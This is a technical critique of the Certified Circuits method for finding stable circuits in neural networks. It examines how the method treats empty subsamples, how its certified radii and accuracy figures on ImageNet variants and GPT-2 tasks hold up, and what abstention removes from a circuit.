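EAP-IG can't average an edge's scores over no prompts, so the program needs a rule for what to return when none are left. The pseudocode for Certified Circuits has no such rule and passes whatever is left to the base algorithm. RS-Del has less trouble with empty inputs because an empty file is valid and Huang and colleagues train their classifier on randomly shortened files. A 250,000-byte file also still has about 1,250 bytes left when RS-Del deletes 99.5% of them.

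The choice of rule matters because the derivation counts empty runs as agreement. When both versions of the dataset lose all their prompts, the two subsamples are identical, but counting them as agreement is valid only if the program returns the same circuit for both. The following table gives the radius that the coupling argument supports under five possible rules, for 100 prompts, τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.99. As before, the radius applies only to the majority label.

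| What the program does with an empty run | Radius | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a circuit with no edges | 59 | No edge can be marked "in" |
| Returns the same fixed set of edges for every dataset | 59 | Only edges in that set can be marked "in" |
| Puts back one prompt, chosen at random | 37 | |
| Draws again until at least one prompt remains | 33 | |
| Uses all 100 prompts | 8 | |

If empty runs returned no edges, at least 37% of the votes on every edge would be "out", so no edge's inclusion probability could exceed 0.63. The lowest threshold is 0.85, so every certified circuit would be empty. Anani and colleagues report working circuits at this deletion probability, so the program must handle empty runs differently.

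A fixed set of edges could arise by accident, for instance if the program sorts undefined scores in the order it stores the edges. The certified circuit would then be part of an arbitrary set unrelated to the task. Small circuits chosen this way would probably not perform the task, but the reported ones do.

Under the more plausible rules, which all use some of the data, the published radius is too large. If the program redraws empty runs, for example, only runs with at least one prompt count. After 59 replacements, just 29% of these runs contain none of the replaced prompts, compared with 55% of all runs in the original calculation. The radius for IOI-Hard would fall from 42 to 24, and the two for Greater-Than would fall from 50 to 29 and from 59 to 33. The IOI radii of 8 and 9 would stay the same, because almost no IOI runs are empty.

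The problem is even clearer in an experiment on images. Anani and colleagues tested radii of up to 59 on concept datasets of different sizes, the smallest with 50 photographs. A radius of 59 allows more edits than it takes to replace all 50, so taken at face value, the guarantee would still hold if every photograph of a crocodile were replaced with one of a car. This is possible only because 61% of the runs are empty at that setting. If empty runs always give the same answer, they decide the majority label of every channel, whatever the photographs show. If the program instead draws again after an empty run, the supported radius is 19.

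Anani and colleagues point out that at this radius the base algorithm gets too little data, about zero to three photographs per run, and that the circuits become worse. They describe this as a loss of quality at large radii, but it also affects what the guarantee means, because we can't learn anything about the concept from a statement about empty datasets.

### How much data does a large radius need?

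Even if the empty runs are filled, the guarantee covers fewer changes when each run keeps more prompts. When p_del is close to 1 and τ is 0.95, the radius is about 0.6 divided by the fraction of prompts each run keeps. So if a run keeps m prompts on average, the guarantee covers changes to about 0.6/m of the dataset. That is 60% of the prompts when runs keep one on average, and 3% when they keep 20. A radius of 59 on 100 prompts is possible only if most runs keep one prompt or none.

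A larger dataset allows a larger radius without starving the base algorithm. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use the same idea for text classification. Their starting point is that long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so they raise the deletion probability with the length of the text, roughly as

p_del = 1 − k / length

which leaves about k words however long the text is. There is also a minimum probability for short texts. Compared with earlier methods that use one rate for every text, this increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points.

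Applied to concept datasets, with k = 20 examples per run and τ = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Examples in the concept dataset | p_del | Radius | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 59 | 3.0% |

The first row is the setting that Anani and colleagues use for most of their image experiments. To get a radius of 59 with the same amount of data per run, they would need 2,000 photographs per class instead of 50. For IOI and Greater-Than this is easy, because a program can generate as many prompts as needed. The researcher has to fix p_del in advance. If it changed whenever an edit changed the dataset's size, the simple formula would no longer apply, and the researcher would need the more complicated bounds from *AdaptDel*.

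## Are the circuits left after abstention smaller and more accurate?

Certified Circuits abstains on unstable components to make circuits more stable, and Anani and colleagues report that this also makes them smaller and more accurate. In the image network ResNet-101, their circuits kept about half as many channels as ordinary circuits and classified 95% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. Their circuits were smaller in nearly every experiment. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class.

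### The experiments

The experiments used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 50 photographs of each as the concept dataset, and tested ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each class, they compared an ordinary top-K circuit with the certified circuit built from 1,000 top-K runs. The accuracy figures measure sufficiency, meaning how well the circuit performs when everything outside it is set to zero.

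Besides ImageNet itself, they used four sets of unusual images:

- OOD-CV shows familiar objects in new settings.
- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, in this case blur.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard for neural networks. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected it by discarding every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, for example, and kept 80. They estimate that people still recognize about 90% of the objects.
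- ImageNet-O, from the same paper, shows objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

For language, they ran EAP-IG with GPT-2 small on the IOI, IOI-Hard and Greater-Than tasks. In both settings, they tried many circuit sizes and reported the size at which each method was most accurate.

### Image circuits

The gains were largest when they ranked the channels of ResNet-101 by relevance, a gradient-based score.

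| Test photographs | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, top-K | Accuracy, certified | Channels kept, top-K | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 42% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept about 1,290 of the 3,840 channels, and the top-K circuits kept about 2,690. All five gains in accuracy are statistically significant. They don't come from the smaller size alone, because the top-K figure is the best result over all the sizes tested, so a top-K circuit with about a third of the channels was no more accurate than 0.83. But the table doesn't show how many channels a top-K circuit needs to come close to 0.83, which may be far fewer than 70%.

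Another weakness of the ImageNet row is that Anani and colleagues test the circuits on the same 50 photographs they used to find them, so both methods probably look better than they would on new photographs. ImageNet-C may also contain blurred copies of those photographs. The certified circuits also lead on the other three sets, which consist of different images, so reuse can't explain their whole advantage.

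Certification helped less when the channels were ranked in other ways. When the ranking used average activation, certification raised accuracy by 2 to 18 percentage points and removed 18–33% of the channels. When the ranking used each channel's rank on individual photographs, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, and the circuits shrank by 2–18%. The gain on OOD-CV wasn't statistically significant. In the vision transformer, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most about two points at their best circuit sizes, but the certified circuits were substantially smaller on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV.

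The headline figures changed between the February 2026 preprint and the ICML version. The preprint reported up to 91% higher accuracy with 45% fewer neurons. Both numbers came from activation scores on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 19% to 37%, so the circuit still misclassified most of the photographs. In the final abstract, Anani and colleagues report "up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components". The 56% is the relative increase from 0.60 to 0.94 on ImageNet-A. The 80% must come from a different experiment, because the largest reduction in ResNet-101 was 52%.

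With rank scores, certification raised the circuits' ImageNet accuracy from 47% to 83% in the preprint, but only from 81% to 82% in the final version. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared because the top-K baseline got better. The other gains may also depend on how well the top-K method was set up.

More photographs per class make it possible to certify a larger radius without losing accuracy. With 50 photographs, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000, the certified circuits at a radius of 59 were more accurate than top-K circuits on all five image sets.

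### Language circuits

On ordinary prompts, circuits from EAP-IG and its certified version both reached 100% accuracy on all three tasks, but the certified circuits had 38–75% fewer edges. Both methods also reached 100% on altered prompts for IOI and Greater-Than. Their accuracy differed only on IOI-Hard with distracting questions and answers in the prompt, where the certified circuit scored 91% and the EAP-IG circuit 85%.

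This six-point gain may be partly luck, because the reported settings are the best of nine on the test prompts. If all nine were equally good and each result had an independent random error of 3 points, the best result would be about 4.5 points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all nine were tested on the same prompts and so tend to make the same errors. Choosing the settings on a separate set of prompts would have avoided the problem.

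The reduction in size is more convincing. Certified circuits with radii of 42, 50 and 59 had almost the same accuracy at every size, and all matched or beat EAP-IG. At such large radii, most runs use at most one or two prompts. An edge that appears in nearly all runs must therefore be important for almost every individual prompt, which may explain why few edges are enough.

### Does the threshold help, or only the voting?

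Certified Circuits differs from an ordinary top-K search in that it combines 1,000 runs and requires near-unanimity among them. To separate the two effects, Anani and colleagues also built circuits by majority vote, keeping every component that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. These circuits were more accurate than single top-K circuits, and the certified ones were more accurate still on all five image sets. Anani and colleagues show the results only as curves, but they describe the gap between certified and majority-vote circuits as wide, especially on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A.

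It may seem odd that voting helps at all, since a single top-K search already averages over all 50 photographs, while each run in the vote has only about 20. One likely reason is that a few photographs with extreme scores can pull up an average. Suppose a channel makes it into the circuit whenever at least one of a few particular photographs is present. The top-K search on the full dataset always keeps it. With a deletion probability of 0.6, the other two methods treat it as follows:

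| Photographs that can each bring the channel in | Runs that keep it | Majority vote | Certified Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | drops it | abstains |
| 2 | 64% | keeps it | abstains |
| 4 | 87% | keeps it | abstains |
| 12 | 99.8% | keeps it | keeps it |

Majority voting removes channels that depend on a single photograph, and the 0.95 threshold also removes those that depend on a few. If these channels respond to accidental details, removing them should make the circuit more accurate on new photographs.

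The gain in accuracy might also come from a better distribution of channels over the layers. A top-K circuit keeps the same fraction of every layer, and a majority vote over such circuits probably stays close to that. Abstention can remove more channels from one layer than from another. For example, a certified circuit could keep 44% of the channels in the first three groups of ResNet-101 and 25% in the last, which would also come to 34% overall. Anani and colleagues suggest that different budgets for different layers could improve the circuits. A useful control would be a top-K circuit with as many channels in each layer as the certified one. If it were equally accurate, the stability of the individual channels would not explain the gain.

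### What does 94% on ImageNet-A mean?

The full ResNet-101 classifies 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, while the certified circuits reach 94%. That doesn't make the circuits a better classifier, because Anani and colleagues test each photograph with the circuit for its own class, which requires knowing the right answer beforehand.

Removing parts of a network can raise this kind of accuracy without improving recognition. Imagine a network with two classes, crocodile and heron, and three channels:

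- The "scales" channel adds 2 points to the crocodile score for each unit of activation.
- The "water" channel adds 1 point to both scores.
- The "beak" channel adds 3 points to the heron score.

The crocodile circuit keeps "scales" and "water" but drops "beak", which only ever counts against the crocodile.

| Photograph | Scales | Water | Beak | Full network | Crocodile circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
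| Crocodile with a beak-like snout | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | heron (3.4 to 2.0) | crocodile (2.0 to 1.0) |
| Heron | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | heron (4.0 to 1.4) | crocodile (1.4 to 1.0) |

The circuit classifies the difficult crocodile correctly but gets the heron wrong. Testing it only on crocodile photographs would show just the first of these changes.

The real results show some signs of this effect. Relevance scores, which presumably measure how much a channel supports the target class, gave the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet-A, at 0.94. Activation and rank scores, which don't measure what a channel contributes to the class, gave 0.36 and 0.28. Anani and colleagues also observe that larger circuits become less accurate because they include features that compete with the class.

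In the preprint's test on photographs of other classes, the full ResNet-101 classified 83% correctly, the top-K circuits 67% and the certified circuits 1%. Anani and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that certified circuits contain only what is specific to their class. But by that standard, a circuit that labeled every photograph "crocodile" would get the best possible result on both tests, with 100% on crocodiles and 0% on other classes. The certified circuits come close to that pattern, with about 95% and 1%.

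The false alarm rate, or how often the crocodile circuit outputs "crocodile" for a photograph of something else, is missing. At a rate of 5%, the circuit would be a good crocodile detector, and the 94% on ImageNet-A would be interesting because it would mean that the network detects the right features in most of these photographs but other features outweigh them. At a rate of 90%, the circuit would hardly detect anything. The 1% accuracy on other classes is compatible with either rate, because the wrong answers could be "crocodile" or any of the other classes.

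A more accurate circuit can also be a worse description of the network. If the full network is right on 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs and the circuit on 94%, they must disagree on at least 87% of them. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes. By this standard, the top-K circuits do better, since their accuracy is closer to the full network's on all five image sets.

The language tests are less prone to the problem. In IOI, the right name changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit that always gave the same answer would fail. Greater-Than is easier to pass with a fixed answer, because a circuit that always preferred "99" as the end year would nearly always be right.

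### What counts as correct on ImageNet-O?

The full ResNet-101 scores 81% on ImageNet-O. This looks odd at first, because the objects in these pictures belong to no ImageNet class, so the network can't name them correctly.

The explanation is probably how Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset. They took pictures of objects outside the 1,000 classes and kept those that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the classes anyway. They meant the pictures to test whether a network gives low confidence to unfamiliar objects, as a good network should. In the Center for AI Safety's *imagenet-o*, a public copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face, one folder contains pictures of the Marburg virus, an X chromosome and the sun's photosphere. According to the label list there, this is the folder for jellyfish, so the label is ResNet-50's wrong answer.

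Anani and colleagues don't state which labels they used, but the full network's 81% score makes sense only if they used the folder names. In that case, 98% accuracy means that the certified circuits repeat ResNet-50's mistakes even more reliably than the full ResNet-101 does. A circuit that had isolated the concept of a jellyfish should be less likely to classify a picture of the sun as a jellyfish. The increase from 81% to 98% fits better with circuits that tend to predict their own class whatever the picture shows, so it shouldn't count as evidence that certified circuits generalize well.

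### Feature pictures, rediscovery and repeated runs

Anani and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. They show the images that most strongly activate individual channels, sorted by whether the method kept the channel, dropped it or abstained. In their main example, the method keeps channels that respond to teeth in the certified circuit and abstains on channels that respond to birds. This fits their view that unstable channels often represent accidental features of the photographs, but a few pictures can't establish how often that is true. In a stronger test, people would judge which channels are relevant to the class without knowing the method's decisions, and researchers would then count how many of the abstentions fall on irrelevant channels.

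They also searched for each circuit a second time, using the shifted photographs instead of the ImageNet ones, and compared the two circuits. The certified circuits had a higher median Jaccard index than the top-K circuits and varied less between classes. ImageNet-O was the exception, with large variation for both methods. This variation would be expected if the "jellyfish" photographs in the second search show viruses and chromosomes.

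This is better evidence for a stable core than the feature pictures, but the choice of circuit size makes it hard to judge. For each image set, Anani and colleagues used the size at which certification had its largest advantage in accuracy. If the certified circuits were also smaller than the top-K circuits, they were at a disadvantage in one respect, because smaller circuits have a lower chance level (about 0.20 with 34% of the channels, compared with 0.54 with 70%).

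Certified and top-K circuits need to be compared at equal size, because differences in size can reverse a result. In the experiment with different search settings, Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works and measured how often two settings led to different statements. With all circuit sizes pooled, the statements differed for 73% of pairs with real circuits and 68% with random ones, so the real circuits looked less stable than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the figures were 27% and 42%, so the real circuits looked more stable.

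Repeated runs on the same photographs gave circuits with an overlap of 0.973, which Anani and colleagues also present as an answer to the instability Méloux and colleagues found. But these runs differ only in the method's random deletions, whereas Méloux and colleagues mainly changed the examples. An ordinary top-K search has no random step, so it would return the same circuit every time on the same photographs and score 1. The 0.973 therefore doesn't show that certified circuits are more stable than ordinary ones.

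### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication. Parekh tests a different consensus method on language models with short factual prompts, varying the pruning settings instead of the examples. Mahale points to earlier research showing that sufficiency scores can be inflated without any change in a model's predictions, but doesn't test abstention.

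The closest study is Żukowska and colleagues' work on vision transformers, which shares two authors with Certified Circuits. It cites the method but doesn't use it, and it also measures accuracy only on the target class. Circuits found for the same class from different samples had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, while Anani and colleagues suspect that unstable components are spurious. If redundancy is the main cause, abstention will also remove useful components.

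Żukowska and colleagues also ran a test that a circuit can't pass just by favouring one class. Writing a word such as "orange" across a photograph can make the image model CLIP classify it as an orange. They searched for the circuit behind this error and weakened the written word's signal there, leaving the rest of the model running. With large text, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening the same number of edges outside the circuit had no such effect.

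Researchers could test certified circuits in a similar way, by disabling the crocodile circuit in the full ResNet-101 and checking whether the network stops recognizing crocodiles but still recognizes other animals. Anani and colleagues have published their code, so others could run this test and measure the false alarm rate without rebuilding the method.

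## What is lost when unstable components are left out?

A component can be unstable because it reflects an accident of the sample, because it matters for only a few examples, or because another component can do the same work. Abstention removes all three kinds, so a certified circuit may lack parts that the behaviour depends on. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found under every condition reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found under most conditions recovered nearly all of it.

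### The trade between coverage and error

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Declining doubtful cases reduces mistakes but leaves more cases unanswered. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, so the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below d.

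El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure the trade with two quantities:

coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[loss(x) · g(x)] / coverage

Here g(x) is 1 if the classifier answers case x and 0 if it declines, and E is the average over all cases. A classifier that answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 4 of those 80 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 5%. Declining every case brings the risk to zero, so a low risk is informative only alongside the coverage.

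El-Yaniv and Wiener also analyse a rule that answers only where all hypotheses that fit the training data agree. If the true hypothesis is among them, the rule never makes a mistake, and no other error-free rule can answer more cases. With a finite set of hypotheses, the share of declined cases falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite set, even a linear classifier may have to decline every case to avoid errors entirely.

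In a circuit, components take the place of cases, so coverage is the share of components on which the method decides, and error is the share of those decisions that other data would reverse. Suppose that 60 channels have an inclusion probability of 0.99, 20 have 0.8 and 20 have 0.6. The table shows how often a new random subsample would reverse a decision.

| Rule | Channels decided | Decisions reversed |
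|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no abstention | 100 | 12.6% |
| Abstain below 0.7 | 80 | 5.8% |
| Abstain below 0.95 | 60 | 1.0% |

The strictest rule looks best by its error rate, but an average run keeps 28 of the 40 channels that it leaves undecided.

High coverage can also be misleading when a circuit is sparse. Suppose a method marks 400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges as "in" and 30,891 as "out", and abstains on 1,200. Its coverage is 96%, but it leaves three times as many edges undecided as it marks "in". For sparse circuits, the ratio of undecided components to those marked "in" is more informative than coverage.

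According to the review in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the classic methods for classifiers control either the risk or the trade-off between risk and coverage. The Certified Circuits guarantee limits how decisions can change but doesn't set a minimum number of decisions, so a method that abstained on every component would satisfy it.

### Why "undecided" acts as "out"

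A circuit test switches off undecided components along with those marked "out". When a medical classifier abstains on a case, by contrast, a doctor can look at it, and the case doesn't count against the classifier.

This changes what a sensible threshold is. Let a be the cost of leaving out a component that belongs in the circuit, b the cost of including one that doesn't, and p the probability that the component belongs. Including it is better when

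p · a > (1 − p) · b

If wrongly including a component is as bad as wrongly leaving one out, the researcher should include every component with an inclusion probability above 0.5, which is a majority vote. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if a wrong inclusion is 19 times as bad as a wrong omission. The 98% agreement that Certified Circuits requires in practice corresponds to a factor of 49. This calculation treats the inclusion probability as the chance that the component belongs in the circuit, which is generous to the base algorithm, but the usual settings clearly favour leaving components out.

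### How abstention grows with the radius

A larger certified radius requires a higher deletion probability, which leaves each run with less data. For τ = 0.95, the smallest deletion probability that gives a radius of r is 0.55^(1/r). The table shows how many photographs remain in an average run at that setting.

| Radius | Deletion probability | 50 photographs | 100 photographs | 500 photographs | 1,000 photographs |
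|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 22.5 | 45 | 225 | 450 |
| 3 | 0.819 | 9.0 | 18 | 90 | 181 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 5.6 | 11 | 56 | 113 |
| 11 | 0.947 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 26 | 53 |
| 59 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |

Anani and colleagues measured the effect in ResNet-101, with the base algorithm set to keep 60% of the channels. With 50 photographs per class, accuracy fell sharply beyond a radius of about 3, and the method abstained on more of the channels, up to 50–75%. With 100 photographs, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary circuits up to a radius of 5 and then dropped. With 500 photographs, accuracy was stable up to a radius of 11, the largest in this comparison, and abstention stayed below 30%.

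These limits all correspond to roughly ten photographs per run. Accuracy starts to fall at about nine per run for circuits from 50 photographs, and at about 11 per run for circuits from 100. The certified circuits that beat ordinary ones at a radius of 59, with 1,000 photographs, also had about ten per run. Ten is only a rule of thumb for these channel rankings and this network, but the similar counts suggest that the amount of data per run matters more than the radius.

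The certified circuits stayed about the same size as the radius grew, even where accuracy fell, so the loss seems to come from which channels survived rather than how many. When Anani and colleagues chose the best circuit size for each setting, accuracy fell less, and the best circuits became smaller at larger radii. With 500 photographs, the highest accuracy was nearly the same at every radius from 1 to 11. A researcher can therefore recover part of the loss by changing how many components each run keeps.

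### What the extra runs cost

For the image circuits of Anani and colleagues, reusing stored scores means that 1,000 runs take about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, instead of 1,000 times as long. The vote count and the statistical test take less than a tenth of that time.

ACDC takes far more compute because it can't reuse scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 ACDC circuits, or almost ten each. At that rate, certifying a single circuit with 1,000 runs would take one GPU more than a year.

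Using fewer runs saves computing time but increases abstention. For GPT-2 small's edges at a threshold of 0.9, the minimum is 165 runs, all of which must agree. With that minimum, an edge with an inclusion probability of 0.98 passes only about 4% of the time, although it would almost always pass with 1,000 runs.

### Components that only a few examples need

Suppose two of the 50 crocodile photographs show the animal under water, and the network needs a certain channel to recognize it in those two but not in the other 48. Assume the base algorithm keeps this channel whenever at least one of the two photographs remains after the deletions. With a deletion probability of 0.6, that happens in 64% of the runs, so Certified Circuits abstains and the test switches the channel off. The network then loses at most two correct answers on the original photographs, or 4 percentage points of accuracy.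 If a third of the new photographs show crocodiles under water, it could lose up to 33 points on those.

A channel that responds to a bird in two of the photographs would also have an inclusion probability of 0.64, so we can't tell the accidental channel from the useful one by the votes.

In general, if any one of k examples is enough to bring a component into the circuit, its inclusion probability exceeds τ when

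k > log(1 − τ) / log p_del

With τ = 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, this takes six supporting examples. With a deletion probability of 0.99, it takes 299, which is 30% of a dataset of 1,000, so a component that matters for a fifth of the examples would get no decision. At a deletion probability of 0.95, raising the threshold τ from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the radius from 8 to 11 but also increases the number of supporting examples needed from 37 to 59.

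These figures are probably too optimistic for large datasets, because a single photograph has little influence on an average over hundreds. With a large dataset, an ordinary search could also miss the underwater channel, in which case abstention would not be the cause.

The researcher can protect a rare case by adding examples of it. Eight more underwater photographs would raise the channel's inclusion probability to 0.994, enough to pass the test. Eight copies of the existing two would do the same without adding any information, so the result depends on how the researcher composed the dataset. Searching for a separate circuit on underwater photographs alone is cleaner, but the researcher has to know that the underwater crocodiles are a special case.

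### Components that can replace each other

If ACDC keeps edge C in half the runs and its substitute D in the other half, Certified Circuits abstains on both. Every ACDC run returns a working circuit, but the certified circuit has no edge left to carry the information.

Statisticians call this problem vote splitting. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) prove that, in a simple case with two equally good stand-ins for a hidden variable, the Lasso tends to pick one or the other with equal probability. Stability selection can then select neither.

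In their simulation, each dataset had 200 observations and 100 variables: ten close stand-ins for an important hidden variable, ten weaker variables with real effects, and 80 of pure noise. In one dataset, the stand-ins had lower selection frequencies than many of the weak variables, even though any one stand-in would have been the best single choice for prediction. Across 1,000 datasets, stability selection predicted worse than a single Lasso fit at most model sizes.

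Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count selections for a whole group, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested, and they prove that the error limits of stability selection still hold. The deletion argument behind Certified Circuits also applies, because each run either keeps at least one of the two edges, C and D, or keeps neither. This would guarantee that the majority of runs keep C or D, without specifying which.

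*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that the remedy depends heavily on a grouping fixed in advance. For circuits, the voting records could help identify the groups. If C and D were unrelated edges that each appeared in half the runs, both would be missing from a quarter of them, but if they replace each other, they are almost never both missing. Checking all pairs among 1,200 undecided edges takes about 719,000 comparisons, which is easy for a computer. The researcher could find the groups in the first batch of runs and test them on the second, so that the same votes aren't used for both.

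How often votes split depends on the base algorithm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe C and D as an OR gate, because either input is enough. They show that ACDC and methods with learned masks usually find only part of an OR gate, while EAP finds none of it. The following function shows why:

output = min(1, C + D)

If both edges have the value 1 on the clean prompt, lowering one slightly doesn't change the output. EAP's gradient is therefore zero for both, and EAP leaves them out before any vote. EAP-IG also takes gradients closer to the corrupted prompt, where the sum is still below 1, so it gives both edges the same positive score and will usually keep or drop them together. Vote splitting is therefore mainly a danger for a certified version of ACDC, which Anani and colleagues didn't test.

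### Strict and lenient agreement in the Pythia models

The word-frequency experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows what can be lost by requiring strict agreement. They compared the full ACDC circuits with the edges found in all five conditions and with those found in at least three.

| Model | Accuracy, full circuit | Accuracy, edges in all five | Share retained | Gap closed by edges in at least three |
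|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.417 | 0.295 | 71% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.922 | 0.618 | 67% | 100.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.964 | 0.514 | 53% | 100.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.931 | 0.417 | 45% | 105.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.879 | 0.124 | 14% | 105.5% |

The last column shows how much of the difference between the two accuracies the more lenient rule recovers. Values above 100% mean the shared edges did slightly better than the full circuit, possibly because they include edges that an individual search missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't rely on the figure for Pythia-70M, because that model performs the task poorly.

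The edges found in all five conditions are clearly important, since the rest of the circuit has an accuracy of about zero without them, but they aren't enough on their own. Strict agreement loses so much partly because small chances of omission add up. An edge that each search finds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, appears in all five only 59% of the time but in at least three 99% of the time. Redundancy adds to the loss when edges can substitute for one another and different searches keep different ones.

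Overlap between searches is also low when the condition stays the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for one frequency band appeared in all three searches for that band, so keeping only those edges would leave out about three quarters of the total. Yet a circuit from one search worked just as well on the data from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

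Subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Circuits made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions averaged 99.6–103.8% of the original circuits' accuracy, but those made only of edges found in all five did much worse.

In the image networks, by contrast, the strict threshold beat a majority vote. One reason may be that a circuit's measured accuracy can rise when it loses channels that favour other classes. The copying task has a different right answer for every prompt, so such losses help little. Another reason may be that Anani and colleagues tried many circuit sizes and reported the best, which lets a strict method make up for abstentions by keeping more components in each run. On ordinary IOI prompts, their best certified circuit had about 4,200 edges, or 13% of those in GPT-2 small. The ACDC circuits in Pythia-1.4B had about 2.8% of the model's edges, and Bayat Makou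 and colleagues didn't enlarge them to compensate for strict agreement.

### When is a larger, less certain circuit better?

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to decide how often a classifier should decline: assign a penalty to declining, limit the error, or require a minimum coverage. A researcher who wants a circuit to work on its own could adapt the third by setting a minimum accuracy on new examples and choosing the strictest threshold at which the circuit meets it. In most of the Pythia models, requiring three of the five conditions to agree preserved about 95% of the full circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-410M, requiring four often did too.

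A strict circuit is preferable for claims about single components. Missing heads don't weaken the claim that a particular attention head takes part in IOI, but they do matter if the circuit is supposed to explain the whole behaviour. Anani and colleagues warn that readers could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one. Publishing the undecided components with their inclusion frequencies would show readers what might be missing.

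The researcher can also test the circuit with the undecided components switched off and then with them on. If the accuracy is the same, the behaviour doesn't need them. If switching them on raises accuracy much more than switching on an equal number of random components, the strict circuit is missing useful components.

Sometimes even a majority vote is too strict. An auditor may want to know whether a model uses gender when it ranks job applications, or a developer may want to disable a behaviour altogether. Both need to find every route, including the backups, because a single missed route can keep the behaviour going. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. A complete circuit must include every edge of each OR gate, whereas one edge per gate is enough for a faithful circuit.

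More runs of the usual search may not find all the backups, because the backups hide each other's effects. Chen and colleagues therefore also search in the other direction, starting from a corrupted run and restoring clean activations. Restoring either C or D is then enough to bring back the output, so this search finds both edges. However, it misses edges that work only in combination, so Chen and colleagues combine the results of both searches.

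## Can a stable circuit still be wrong?

A component can appear in every run and still be unrelated to the concept. If all 50 crocodile photographs show water, a channel that responds to water can be as stable as one that responds to teeth, and a researcher can't distinguish the two by resampling those photographs. A circuit can also remain stable when the data is resampled but change almost completely when the researcher switches scoring methods.

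### Which spurious cues can abstention remove?

Anani and colleagues argue that abstention removes spurious cues, which are features that often accompany a concept but aren't part of it. In their circuit for digital watches in ResNet-101, for example, the channels the method kept responded to watch faces and dials, while most of those it abstained on responded to hands, wrists or unrelated patterns. The certified circuit was 34% smaller than the ordinary one and 26% more accurate.

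Abstention can catch wrists if some of the photographs show one and others don't. Suppose the base algorithm keeps a water channel whenever more than half of the photographs left in a run show water. With 50 photographs and a deletion probability of 0.6, the result depends on how many of them show water:

| Photographs with water | Runs that keep the water channel | Certified Circuits |
|---|---|---|
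| 10 | 0.02% | drops it |
| 20 | 10% | abstains |
| 30 | 84% | abstains |
| 40 | 99.95% | keeps it |
| 50 | 100% | keeps it |

Here the method abstains on cues that appear in roughly 17 to 34 of the photographs. An ordinary search would usually leave out rarer cues anyway, and more common ones get into the certified circuit. These limits would be different in a real search, where channels compete for places in the circuit, but a cue doesn't have to appear in every photograph to be certified.

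The guarantee against dataset edits also protects the water channel. If every run keeps the channel, replacing one photograph with one of a crocodile on land can't remove its majority. Anani and colleagues conclude that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", but the theorem covers only edits to the dataset. In their impact statement, they more carefully describe the guarantees as relative to a specific concept dataset.

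Very common cues are a problem in image collections. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites graffiti on freight cars and watermarks on pictures of cardboard boxes. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that an image network's features for nails, hammers and screws may include hands and fingers, because photographs of these objects typically show someone holding them.

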